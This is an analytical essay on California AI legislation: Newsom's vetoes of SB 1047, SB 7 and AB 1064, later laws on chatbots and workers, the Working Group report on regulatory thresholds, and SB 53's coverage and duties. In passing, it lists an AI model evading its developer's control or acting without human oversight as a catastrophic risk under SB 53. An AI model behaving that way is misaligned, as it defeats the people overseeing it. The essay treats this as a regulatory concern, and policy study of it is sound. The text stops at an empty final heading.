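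Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his message, which appears in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he shared the concern that unregulated software could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He had made much the same complaint in 2024 about SB 1047 and "even the most basic functions". He had also criticised that bill for regulating models by size without considering whether they were used for critical decisions. SB 7 was based on decisions instead of size, and he still found it too broad.

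Newsom could want a law limited to the most serious decisions without contradicting himself. He cited SB 7's rule against using customer ratings as the main input to a decision as an example of what he disliked in the bill. He thought the ratings could help employers reward good workers, and he wanted legislators to address unfair uses of them instead of banning the practice.

His last reason is less convincing. He wrote that the privacy agency's forthcoming rules would partly cover discipline and dismissal, and that the state should see how well they worked before passing another law. But in April he had asked the agency to scale back these rules. Opposing the stronger version and then citing the weaker one as a reason to wait suggests that he did not badly want protection against unfair automated decisions.

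On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill about children and companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or another personal relationship. Companies could have offered these chatbots to children only if they were "not foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. In his veto message, included in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Newsom called the harms "abhorrent" but feared that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products.

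That worry was partly justified. A general chatbot that answers questions about dieting could foreseeably say something that encourages an eating disorder, particularly if it does not know that the child has one. A company might conclude that the only safe course was to exclude everyone under 18. But legislators had already narrowed the bill to the worst kinds of behaviour, and its definition excluded bots used only for customer service or technical help.

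Newsom had also signed a milder chatbot bill, SB 243. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. He promised to work on another bill the next year. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) noted it was unclear what changes would satisfy him.

Newsom made similar arguments about other everyday harms that month. SB 771 would have made social media companies liable when their algorithms spread content that broke civil rights laws. He called the bill premature and wanted the state to find out first whether existing laws were enough. SB 11 would have required a warning wherever users could ask an AI tool to copy someone's likeness. He doubted that a warning would stop people who meant to impersonate others.

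Newsom did not generally oppose rules on everyday harms. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists more than a dozen AI bills he signed in that session. One stops companies from presenting an AI system's health advice as coming from a licensed professional. Another prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. He tended to accept bills that targeted one identifiable abuse and reject those that imposed duties on a whole class of software.

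SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, is the most direct evidence of what he wanted in place of SB 1047. It addresses catastrophic risk, and it uses SB 1047's compute threshold and none of his three criteria. Latham & Watkins contrast it with Colorado's AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" systems by their use. Colorado's law would have been an obvious model if Newsom had wanted a law built around high-risk settings and critical decisions.

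The catastrophe reading also has difficulty explaining why Newsom accepted SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, if he mainly wanted a better choice of models to regulate. But SB 53 is much lighter. According to Latham & Watkins, SB 1047 had larger penalties and would have required developers to take steps against misuse by others. Newsom may have cared more about how severe the duties were than about which models they covered, even though his letter gave so much space to the choice of models.

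### The laws of September 2026

A year later, Newsom signed stronger laws on both subjects where he had vetoed bills. On 10 September 2026 he signed 13 bills to protect children online. One was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law requires companion chatbot companies to assess risks to children, prepare for conversations about suicide, offer parental controls and hire independent auditors. By default, a child may use a chatbot for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, though parents can change the settings.

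SB 1119 meets Newsom's objection to AB 1064 because it does not require a company to prove that its chatbot could never do something harmful. The law still has substantial requirements, including outside audits for chatbots of any size. Newsom accepted these audits, although they had been among the heavier duties in SB 1047. He also kept his 2025 promise to find a way to protect children without a ban.

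On 30 September, Newsom signed SB 947, which has the same nickname as SB 7. Under SB 947, employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system. If they rely on one for most of the decision, a person must confirm the decision using other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In his veto of SB 7, Newsom had expressed sympathy for rules on discipline and dismissal. A companion bill, SB 951, requires that if AI has caused a mass layoff, the employer say so in the legally required notice.

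The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills because of the costs and possible penalties. Newsom signed them anyway, along with limits on workplace surveillance. He said that AI should expand opportunity and "not come at the expense of workers and families".

The Office of the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists further laws Newsom signed that day. One, a health care law separate from the state's rules on frontier models, requires that doctors be free to use their own judgment when an AI tool advises them. It also requires developers of such tools to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. These requirements are almost exactly what someone who took the three criteria literally would have wanted, since they apply to critical decisions in a high-risk setting.

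The same batch included AB 1864, which requires companies that make genetic material to order to verify their customers' identities and screen what they ship. Like SB 1047, it aims in part to keep dangerous biological material out of the wrong hands, but it puts the check at the point where an attacker would need to buy something. That check applies whether the attacker got help from a large model, a small one or a textbook. If Newsom wanted better-targeted protection against catastrophe in 2024, AB 1864 is a good example of what it might look like.

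His office described all of these laws as parts of one "AI safety framework". By 2026 California had rules on many kinds of AI harm, but they were in separate laws, each with its own test for whom it covered. Newsom had described this arrangement in his veto message two years earlier.

The laws of 2026 are weaker evidence about Newsom's motives in 2024. By then AI had become far more capable and the politics had changed. The California Federation of Labor Unions had sponsored both SB 947 and SB 951. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, presented the signings as a rebuke to President Trump, who had just hosted AI executives at the White House. Newsom did little to discourage this reading. On the same day, he signed an order declaring that California would keep using the term "artificial intelligence", after the Trump administration had adopted "Super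 Intelligence".

Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, welcomed the laws but added that they were some of the only ones of their kind in the country. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told him that much more remained to be done. Even in 2026, Newsom had not signed the kind of general law on automated decisions that one would expect under the everyday-harms reading.

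### Pressure before the veto

The technology industry and fellow Democrats put heavy pressure on Newsom to veto SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, one of the party's most powerful figures, and other California members of Congress publicly called for a veto. The law firm Covington & Burling, in *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024), thought it unusual for them to do so on a state bill.

Voters do not seem to have shared the opposition to the bill. The Center for AI Policy put support at 77 percent of Californians, and the AI Policy Institute's poll had also found a majority in favour. But most voters did not hold firm views, so a governor would have risked little with them by taking either side, and the people who could help or hurt him were those who cared most about the bill.

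Wiener complained that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the Legislature, which also supports the political reading. If Newsom's main concern was scope, his staff could have asked for amendments then. But Wiener was not a neutral witness, and governors often avoid negotiating over bills that may never reach them.

A comparison of Newsom's reasons with those of the bills' opponents is more revealing. On 18 September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies had sent him a letter asking him to veto SB 7. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association had campaigned against AB 1064, and the Legislature's analysis quotes its argument. Newsom's wording was close to his opponents' in all three cases:

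| Bill | What opponents wrote | What Newsom wrote |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Courts could apply it to "even pedestrian software" (Y Combinator) | Stringent standards for "even the most basic functions" |
| SB 7 | It regulates "even low-risk applications" (California Chamber of Commerce) | Burdens on "even the most innocuous tools" |
| AB 1064 | It "effectively BANS access" for anyone under 18 (industry coalition) | It could lead to "a total ban" for minors |

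The resemblance suggests that industry's arguments reached Newsom and that he found them useful, but it does not show whether he believed them. Governors hear from both sides before deciding on a bill, and a governor who is persuaded by an argument will tend to repeat it.

Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto of AB 1064, which the group had sponsored, on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". KQED wrote in April 2025 that Newsom had a reputation in Sacramento for "lending a friendly ear to industry concerns", but that he had also signed many bills that consumer advocates liked.

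The bills that companies fight hardest are often the broadest, so a governor who gave in to industry and one who sincerely disliked broad rules would have vetoed many of the same bills. Narrower bills that business opposed anyway are more useful for distinguishing the two motives. Newsom signed two of these, SB 947 and SB 951, which is evidence that he was not simply doing what business groups asked, at least by 2026. A defender of the political reading could reply that he was then answering to unions instead. But if every signature and veto counts as a response to pressure from somebody, the political reading fits any decision he could make, so none of his decisions can be evidence for it.

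### Which reading fits best

The evidence is strongly against reading the veto as a request for a law covering everyday harms. Newsom wanted some protection against unfair decisions and misuse of personal data, but he did not ask for it in the law that would replace SB 1047. In 2025 he could have had broad rules on those subjects, but he asked an agency to narrow them and then vetoed a bill.

The best reading of Newsom's veto is that he wanted a law focused on catastrophic harm. This fits his letter, his request to the experts and his signing of SB 53, though it doesn't explain his mention of "sensitive data". It is less certain how much he cared about targeting the right models. He never said which smaller models a law should cover or how it should identify them, and a year later he accepted the model-size test he had criticised.

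Political motives may partly explain why Newsom rejected SB 1047 outright and why he chose arguments that opponents of regulation had already used, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. He may well have believed the bill was badly targeted and also been relieved to have a reason to veto it.

Records from the governor's office in the summer of 2024 could change this assessment. If his staff had proposed adding rules for hiring or medical software to SB 1047, that would make a much stronger case that he wanted the law to cover everyday harms. Proposals to cover dangerous small models would show that his concern about which models the bill targeted was serious. The strongest support for the political reading would be evidence that he had decided on a veto before anyone had worked out the objection to the bill's scope.

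## What the Working Group report said about whom to regulate

Newsom criticised SB 1047's choice of models without saying which ones a better law should cover. The three experts he named on the day of the veto were Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. They addressed that question in the Working Group report, publishing a draft in March 2025 and the final text on 17 June.

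### The request and the people who answered it

Newsom's request could be read broadly or narrowly. The Office of the Governor of California had announced that the experts would help develop guardrails for "deploying" generative AI, which could include how a hospital or an employer uses it, but also that they would focus on frontier models. The experts chose the narrower reading. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) describes their task as helping the state assess the capabilities of generative AI and where it might head, "focusing on frontier models".

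The Working Group planned to review recent research, publish a draft early in 2025, and then write a final version for the governor and the Legislature. Unlike Newsom's objections to SB 1047, this advice would reach legislators while they could still amend a bill.

The people involved had taken different sides on SB 1047. Li had opposed the bill, while Yoshua Bengio, one of the draft's outside reviewers, had supported it. Miles Brundage, who had commented on the veto message, and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued for judging AI by its context, also reviewed the draft. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. All of the contributors wrote as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

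The draft came out on 18 March 2025, and academics, experts and others were invited to comment, according to the California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). They had three weeks to respond, and the group received more than 60 responses. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

### "Trust but verify"

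Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against any bill, though a California State Assembly committee analysis later described SB 53 as an attempt to implement their recommendations. They offered eight principles for legislators to draw on:

1. Targeted rules should balance AI's benefits against its material risks.
2. Policymakers should use many kinds of evidence, including history, simulations and predictions as well as observed harms.
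3. Early decisions deserve particular care, because they shape what is possible later.
4. Rules should protect consumers, draw on companies' expertise and reward good safety practices.
5. Companies should be more open, since the public knows too little about how they build and test models.
6. The main ways to achieve this are protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations and published information.
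7. Governments should collect reports of harm after models are in use, and check whether existing regulators have the powers to respond.
8. Thresholds should suit the purpose of each rule, and lawmakers should be able to change them.

The Working Group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The state would rely on developers' knowledge of their own models, but it would also have them publish information about their safety work and let independent experts check it. The group based this approach partly on the history of tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research on smoking, and energy companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally. It argued that a government should not have to depend on an industry's account of its own products. It did not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

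MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025) said perhaps the most surprising feature of the draft was how close its principles were to the final version of SB 1047. Both included outside audits, whistleblower protections and incident reports. SB 1047 would also have banned the release of dangerous models, which none of the eight principles calls for.

Some readers wanted firmer advice. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had sponsored bills on AI in elections, told the news site CalMatters that the draft mostly urged the state to wait and see. He feared this advice would slow bills against already documented harms. About 30 AI bills were before the Legislature at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, also wanted more specific proposals but thought the draft was progress.

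Stein's complaint is only partly fair. The Working Group report warned that the opportunity to make good early rules might not last, so it was not recommending delay. But it explained how to choose a threshold for deciding whom to regulate without proposing one.

### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues defined a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a set value and places extra duties on anyone above it. Such rules are common in laws outside AI. For example, federal labour law can exempt American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

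The authors thought thresholds were necessary but always imperfect. Most risks increase gradually, whereas a legal threshold is abrupt. Lawmakers also have to choose something they can measure, even if they cannot fully measure the danger. Arnold and Bernardo, in their comments on the draft, compared thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though nothing important changes between 65 and 66 miles per hour.

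For foundation models, the authors described four kinds of threshold and gave an example of each from another field:

| What the threshold measures | Possible use in AI | Comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from US rules on recording workplace injuries |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Factories need certain US air-pollution permits if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
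| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Accessible parts of US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

The comparison with air pollution makes training compute seem a better basis for regulation than it is, because factory emissions harm people's lungs directly and the computation used to train a model does not directly harm anyone. A compute threshold is more like a permit rule based on a factory's construction cost, which regulators could check easily but which is a poor guide to the factory's emissions.

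A good model-level threshold would need a measurement as reliable as the test for lead in toys. Laboratories have standard ways to measure lead, so two of them should get nearly the same result from the same toy. Evaluators of AI models have no equally reliable way to measure how much a model would help someone attack a power grid.

SB 1047 belongs in the second row, because both of its thresholds measured the resources used to develop a model. The Working Group report described the bill as using a monetary threshold of $100 million, which is incomplete, because a model also had to exceed 10^26 operations.

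### Matching the threshold to the law

The Working Group's main rule was that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect startups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they can cover models that show this ability in tests. If they are worried about large-scale social disruption, they can cover models that a very large number of people depend on.

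By this rule, test results would have suited SB 1047 better than compute did. The bill was meant to prevent critical harms, such as attacks with biological weapons, and a test of whether a model can help make such a weapon is more relevant to that purpose than the amount of compute used to train it.

But the authors added three practical tests, which often favour compute. The first is when a developer learns the relevant figure. The second is how easy the figure is to measure, including whether experts agree on a method. The third is whether outsiders can check it. The main candidates compare as follows:

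| Quantity | When the developer knows it | How easy it is to measure | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly authoritative methods exist | Possibly, if they run or monitor the data centres |
| Results of risk evaluations | After building the model | It is unclear which evaluations are good enough to trust | Yes, by repeating the evaluations |
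| Downstream impact | After release | Developers may lack the information, especially for open models | Governments may need new ways to monitor the market |

Timing matters because it is hard to apply a duty before anyone knows who has it. The report gave the example of rules on training data. A developer that learns only after release that a law covers its model can't go back and choose different training data.

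The same problem affects SB 1047's duties. Of the three quantities in the table, only compute could have triggered the duty to guard against theft before training began. The assessment before release could have depended on test results, and the duty to report incidents could have depended on how widely people used the model. A bill that followed this reasoning might have used a different threshold for each duty.

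The Working Group warned about laws that let companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. It cited research on a New York City law on automated hiring tools, where widespread "null compliance" may have kept the rules from having much effect. That law regulated AI by its use rather than by model size. An employer could decide that its software did not influence hiring decisions enough to count, and outsiders had little way to tell whether this was true. Compute thresholds also depend on companies' own figures, but a count of computing operations leaves less room for interpretation than a judgement about influence.

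### Company size

The Working Group report called generic thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable". DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small organisation could build an influential and potentially risky model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were themselves small by some measures, such as headcount. A headcount threshold could also cover an enormous company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI, because it would count employees who did not work on AI.

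The Working Group report accepted that exemptions for small firms might suit a law meant to encourage startups, but it objected to using ordinary measures of company size that ignored how the AI industry works. Such exemptions create a difficulty when legislators also want to prevent catastrophic harm, because the law will miss a dangerous model if a small company builds it.

To manage this conflict, Arnold and Bernardo suggested that a law could give small developers only some of the duties, for example requiring reports but not the full set of evaluations. It could also explicitly exempt certain groups, which they thought would often calm disputes over where exactly to set a threshold. They agreed with the draft that compute, combined with other measures, was better than company size.

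### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone to decide whom to regulate. They argued that the link between compute and capability is weakening because of better algorithms, more computing power spent after training, distillation, and training on data generated by other models. They added that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and that compute doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how widely others adopt it.

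The Working Group nevertheless said compute may be "the most attractive option" among measures of cost, because dataset size and monetary cost were harder to compare fairly between developers. That difficulty is a stronger objection to SB 1047's $100 million floor than to its threshold of 10^26 operations. Two developers could spend different sums on the same amount of computation, so the bill needed a further rule about average cloud prices.

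The Working Group report concluded that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as a cheap initial filter to find developers who might deserve more scrutiny. It cited Heim and Koessler, who had proposed this use the year before.

Without such a filter, a law based on test results would require someone to test every model, including those that students train for coursework, to find out which ones the law covered. A compute filter would rule out nearly all models with almost no effort.

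However, a filter can wrongly exclude some models, which would then go untested under the law. To use compute as suggested and still cover DeepSeek's R1, California would have needed a threshold about one-thirtieth of SB 1047's.

A lower threshold is more reasonable if crossing it leads only to a quick evaluation, but more models would then need evaluating. The report did not recommend a threshold or estimate how many models regulators could examine.

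### Risk evaluations and impact

Bommasani and colleagues found thresholds based on risk evaluations and downstream impact "promising" but not yet practical. Both relate more closely than compute to what legislators care about. An evaluation might test how well a model carries out cyberattacks, while impact might include how many people rely on the model or whether employers use it to help decide whom to hire.

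They hoped that pre-deployment testing by the American and British AI safety institutes would help establish which evaluations to trust. Companies' own safety frameworks, which set limits on dangerous capabilities, could be another starting point. Outside auditors would then help ensure that all developers met the same standard.

Evaluations also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly if a bad result would bring them under a law. A rule based on compute avoids this because developers must test any model above the threshold, whatever they expect to find. This is another argument for using evaluations and compute thresholds together.

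An impact threshold, such as a million users, would not cover a model that only its developer uses or one stolen before release. Impact thresholds suit laws about society's dependence on AI much better than laws about weapons, where one user may be enough to cause serious harm.

The Working Group cited the EU AI Act as an example of a flexible system. Besides compute, the EU's regulator may consider a model's test results, the size of its dataset, its energy use and its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

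### How respondents split over the draft

Bommasani and colleagues summarised the responses to the draft without naming anyone. Respondents disagreed most clearly about compute. Some called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the authors to dismiss them more firmly as a poor proxy for risk. Everyone who discussed them acknowledged that they had significant flaws. There was more agreement that any threshold must change over time.

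Arnold and Bernardo favored compute thresholds. They asked that the report recommend capability tests as a second stage, and they proposed four more criteria for choosing a threshold: how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly a company can tell whether it is covered, and how well it keeps up with change. They judged that compute does well on the second and third, reasonably well on the first, and worst on the last. The final report kept only its original three criteria.

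They also explained why legislators tend to resist letting an agency update a threshold. Companies want to plan ahead, legislators fear that an agency will extend a law far beyond its purpose, and agencies may lack the necessary expertise. Their solution included predictable reviews and a clause stating the law's purpose. The clause might let an agency update the threshold only to cover models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. This would stop the agency from extending a law about catastrophes to everyday chatbots.

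The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, was less committed to using compute. It welcomed the discussion of other measures that could complement compute, and thought the question of scope needed more research. It also pointed out that a threshold for new models can miss changes to existing ones. Developers increasingly improve models through frequent small updates, which together can change a model considerably even if no single update seems important enough for a new safety report. The group suggested requiring reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases.

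Some respondents doubted that California had enough technical expertise to regulate AI at all. Others discussed thresholds based on qualitative judgements, or "red lines" that no developer may cross. Some industry representatives were happier with the draft. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told CalMatters that the group had taken care to review existing laws, which would help prevent duplicate rules.

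The final report criticizes relying only on compute more strongly than the draft did and puts more emphasis on updating. It adds discussion of distillation, algorithmic improvements, and the difficulty of regulating modified versions of a model. It also adds that a model's impact depends on more than how many people it reaches.

Elsewhere in the final report, the authors expanded the discussion of state and federal roles, companies' internal use of AI, and whistleblowers who are not employees. They added new evidence of the risks from frontier models and acknowledged that disclosure rules might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, an issue the Center for Democracy & Technology had raised. The final report was more critical of compute thresholds than the draft, but it still did not reject them.

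### The veto's premises compared with the report

In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented the final report as a framework for "workable guardrails", the phrase it had used on the day of the veto. The document did not discuss how far the experts agreed with the reasons in the veto message, and their support varies a good deal from one reason to another.

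**Rules should follow actual risk, regardless of cost and compute.** The Working Group shared this aim but didn't accept Newsom's sharp choice between measuring compute and evaluating a system's real risks. It described every threshold as a compromise between the danger legislators care about and what can be measured. Evaluating risk directly was one of its four options, and it thought that option had practical problems too. Newsom's phrase "regardless of these factors" goes further than the Working Group did, since the group would have allowed compute to help decide which systems to evaluate.

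The report partly supported Newsom's claim that small, specialised models may be as dangerous as large ones. It said that many small "entities" can produce risky models, but this is a claim about the size of companies, not models. It also accepted that greater scale had "largely, but not exclusively" driven recent improvements in AI. Its remark that different kinds of models need different amounts of compute does support Newsom's claim for biological models. However, its discussion of thresholds did not claim that small models were generally as dangerous as large ones.

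The Working Group report did not make Newsom's argument that a law limited to the largest models could create a false sense of security. It treated it as normal for a law to concentrate on a smaller group that deserves more attention. Its closest concern was "transparency washing", in which companies publish information that changes nothing. In response, it recommended clear standards, public disclosure and a plan for using what companies disclose.

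The Working Group's proposal for reporting harms would also reduce the danger of complacency. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. Regulators could then learn about harms that nobody had predicted, possibly including some from models below a law's threshold.

**The bill ignored high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data.** The final report recognised that the type of use matters as well as the number of users. It mentioned systems that affect people's chances in employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice, and elsewhere gave hiring and decisions about benefits as examples of high-stakes uses. The authors probably added this after the draft, as part of the new material on impact. They also observed that discussing the safety of a knife is different from discussing "the safety of a knife on a playground".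 They did not include sensitive data among their criteria for a threshold.

The Working Group's idea of impact is still quite different from a use-based rule, because the group was discussing which foundation model developers a law should cover. If thousands of employers screened applicants with software built on one model, that model's developer might take on extra duties. Under a use-based rule such as the EU's, the company selling the screening software would have duties too, even if it had few customers and used an obscure model.

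Several respondents asked for rules organised around uses, especially in areas with critical risks, or for more attention to the settings in which people deploy AI. The authors listed these topics as outside their scope, which they had based on their interpretation of Newsom's request. They also left out AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centres, and the full range of ways people can misuse AI. They never compared a use-based law with a size-based one, the choice Newsom's veto message had raised, so he can't cite the report as a finding that use-based rules are better.

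Newsom complained that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to basic functions. The Working Group report supports a milder form of this complaint, since it said duties should be "commensurate with the associated risk". If compute is only a first filter, a large model that does well in a risk evaluation should face few further duties, but SB 1047 required an annual audit of every covered developer. The report did not suggest exempting general-purpose models on the grounds that most users ask for simple things. It treated foundation models as a distinct subject for regulation because others can adapt them to so many purposes.

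The Working Group agreed with Newsom that policy needs evidence, but did not think legislators had to wait for harm to occur. It supported him most clearly on adaptability, arguing that a law should let officials change both the value of a threshold and the quantity it measures. SB 1047 would have let the state agency revise the compute thresholds but not replace compute with another measure.

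## How SB 53 used the report, and where it departed from it

Senator Scott Wiener's second frontier AI bill, SB 53, repeats much of the Working Group report in its findings, and its main duties follow the group's "trust but verify" approach. But whom it regulates depends on training compute and company revenue, although the group had advised against relying on compute alone and against ordinary measures of company size.

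### From January to September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), though MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) dates the introduction to February. It began mainly as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Some supporters of SB 1047 were disappointed that it lacked the earlier bill's reporting and audit requirements. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 in May.

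Wiener rewrote the bill in July, three weeks after the Working Group published its final report. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. They would require developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not make developers liable for harm or stop them from releasing a dangerous model. MultiState reported that Wiener summed this up on social media as "No liability".

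The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill in most respects. According to its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener agreed to require annual independent audits from 2030 and to make developers disclose the capability levels at which they would add safeguards. He also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

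Legislators weakened the bill on 29 August and weakened it much more on 5 September. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the Assembly passed it 57 to 7 on 12 September and that the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum training cost, so its coverage will not shrink as computing gets cheaper.

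A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a wealthy company from avoiding the main duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
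|---|---|---|
| **Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations** | Basic report on each new frontier model, incident reports, whistleblower rules | The same duties, plus a published safety framework, risk summaries and civil penalties |
| **Has not** | No duties | No duties |

The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

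The main duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines by both scale and cause. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The frontier model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
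- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 covers a narrower set of disasters than SB 1047, which also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity and had a damage threshold half as high.

### What companies must do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

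The law sets no minimum standard for these safeguards. Each company chooses its own, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow them. A company that promises less therefore runs less risk of a penalty, although outsiders can read and compare companies' frameworks.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering topics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in the "system cards" that many of them already publish.

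Large developers must also send the state Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their frontier models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If lives are at immediate risk, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no penalty under this provision. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of $10 million or more.

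The San Francisco Public Press divided the maximum penalty by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. This is a little misleading, because the law penalises failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow a framework, not the deaths themselves. Victims keep whatever rights they have under other laws.

### Wording taken from the report

The California Legislature declared in the law's findings that the Working Group had "recommended sound principles", and then repeated several of them almost word for word:

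| Principle in the Working Group report | Finding in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Targeted interventions should balance AI's benefits and material risks | (d) Nearly identical, but with "the potential for material risks" |
| Policymakers can align incentives to protect consumers, use industry's expertise and recognise leading safety practices | (e) Nearly identical |
| Greater transparency, given current information deficits, can advance accountability, competition and public trust | (g) The same, without the information deficits |
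| Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information are key instruments of transparency | (h) The same, without third-party evaluations |
| Reporting systems enable monitoring of AI's effects after release, and the updating of regulators' powers | (i) Only the part about monitoring |

None of the findings repeats the group's principle that a threshold should suit the purpose of the rule.

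The phrase "third-party evaluations" was already missing from the July text, before the committee added audits to the bill, so the later removal of the audits does not explain its absence. The committee then quoted the Working Group at length on the value of outside assessment but did not restore the phrase.

Other changes after the July hearing made the findings more cautious. The July draft cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, which became "concern" in the final law. The draft also included a finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations covered the current frontier and only those developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee removed that finding, so the law gives no specific reason for choosing that number.

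SB 53 also adopted some of the report's practical proposals. It requires developers to report serious incidents and lets members of the public do so voluntarily. Like SB 1047, it covers models that companies use internally, which the group had raised as a concern.

### The annual review of definitions

The group's work on thresholds is most visible in section 22757.14. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, lists the Legislature as the recipient.

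The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out what it must consider. Three of the criteria closely match the practical tests in the Working Group report:

| Working Group's test | Department's criterion |
|---|---|
| When the developer learns the relevant figure | Whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law covers it |
| How easy the figure is to measure | How complex it is to decide who is covered, with a preference for simplicity |
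| Whether outsiders can check it | Whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer |

The department must also consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government.

Critics feared that SB 1047 would become obsolete because officials could not replace compute with other measures, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 partly meets this criticism. In its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the department may recommend definitions based on a model's capabilities. Only the Legislature can adopt them, however. Compared with SB 1047, which would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation, SB 53 allows a wider review but gives officials less power to act on it.

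The review's aim is also narrow, because the definition of a frontier model is supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A small model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was otherwise unremarkable would not fit that description. The three practical criteria also tend to favour compute over tests of dangerous capabilities.

### What the September amendments removed

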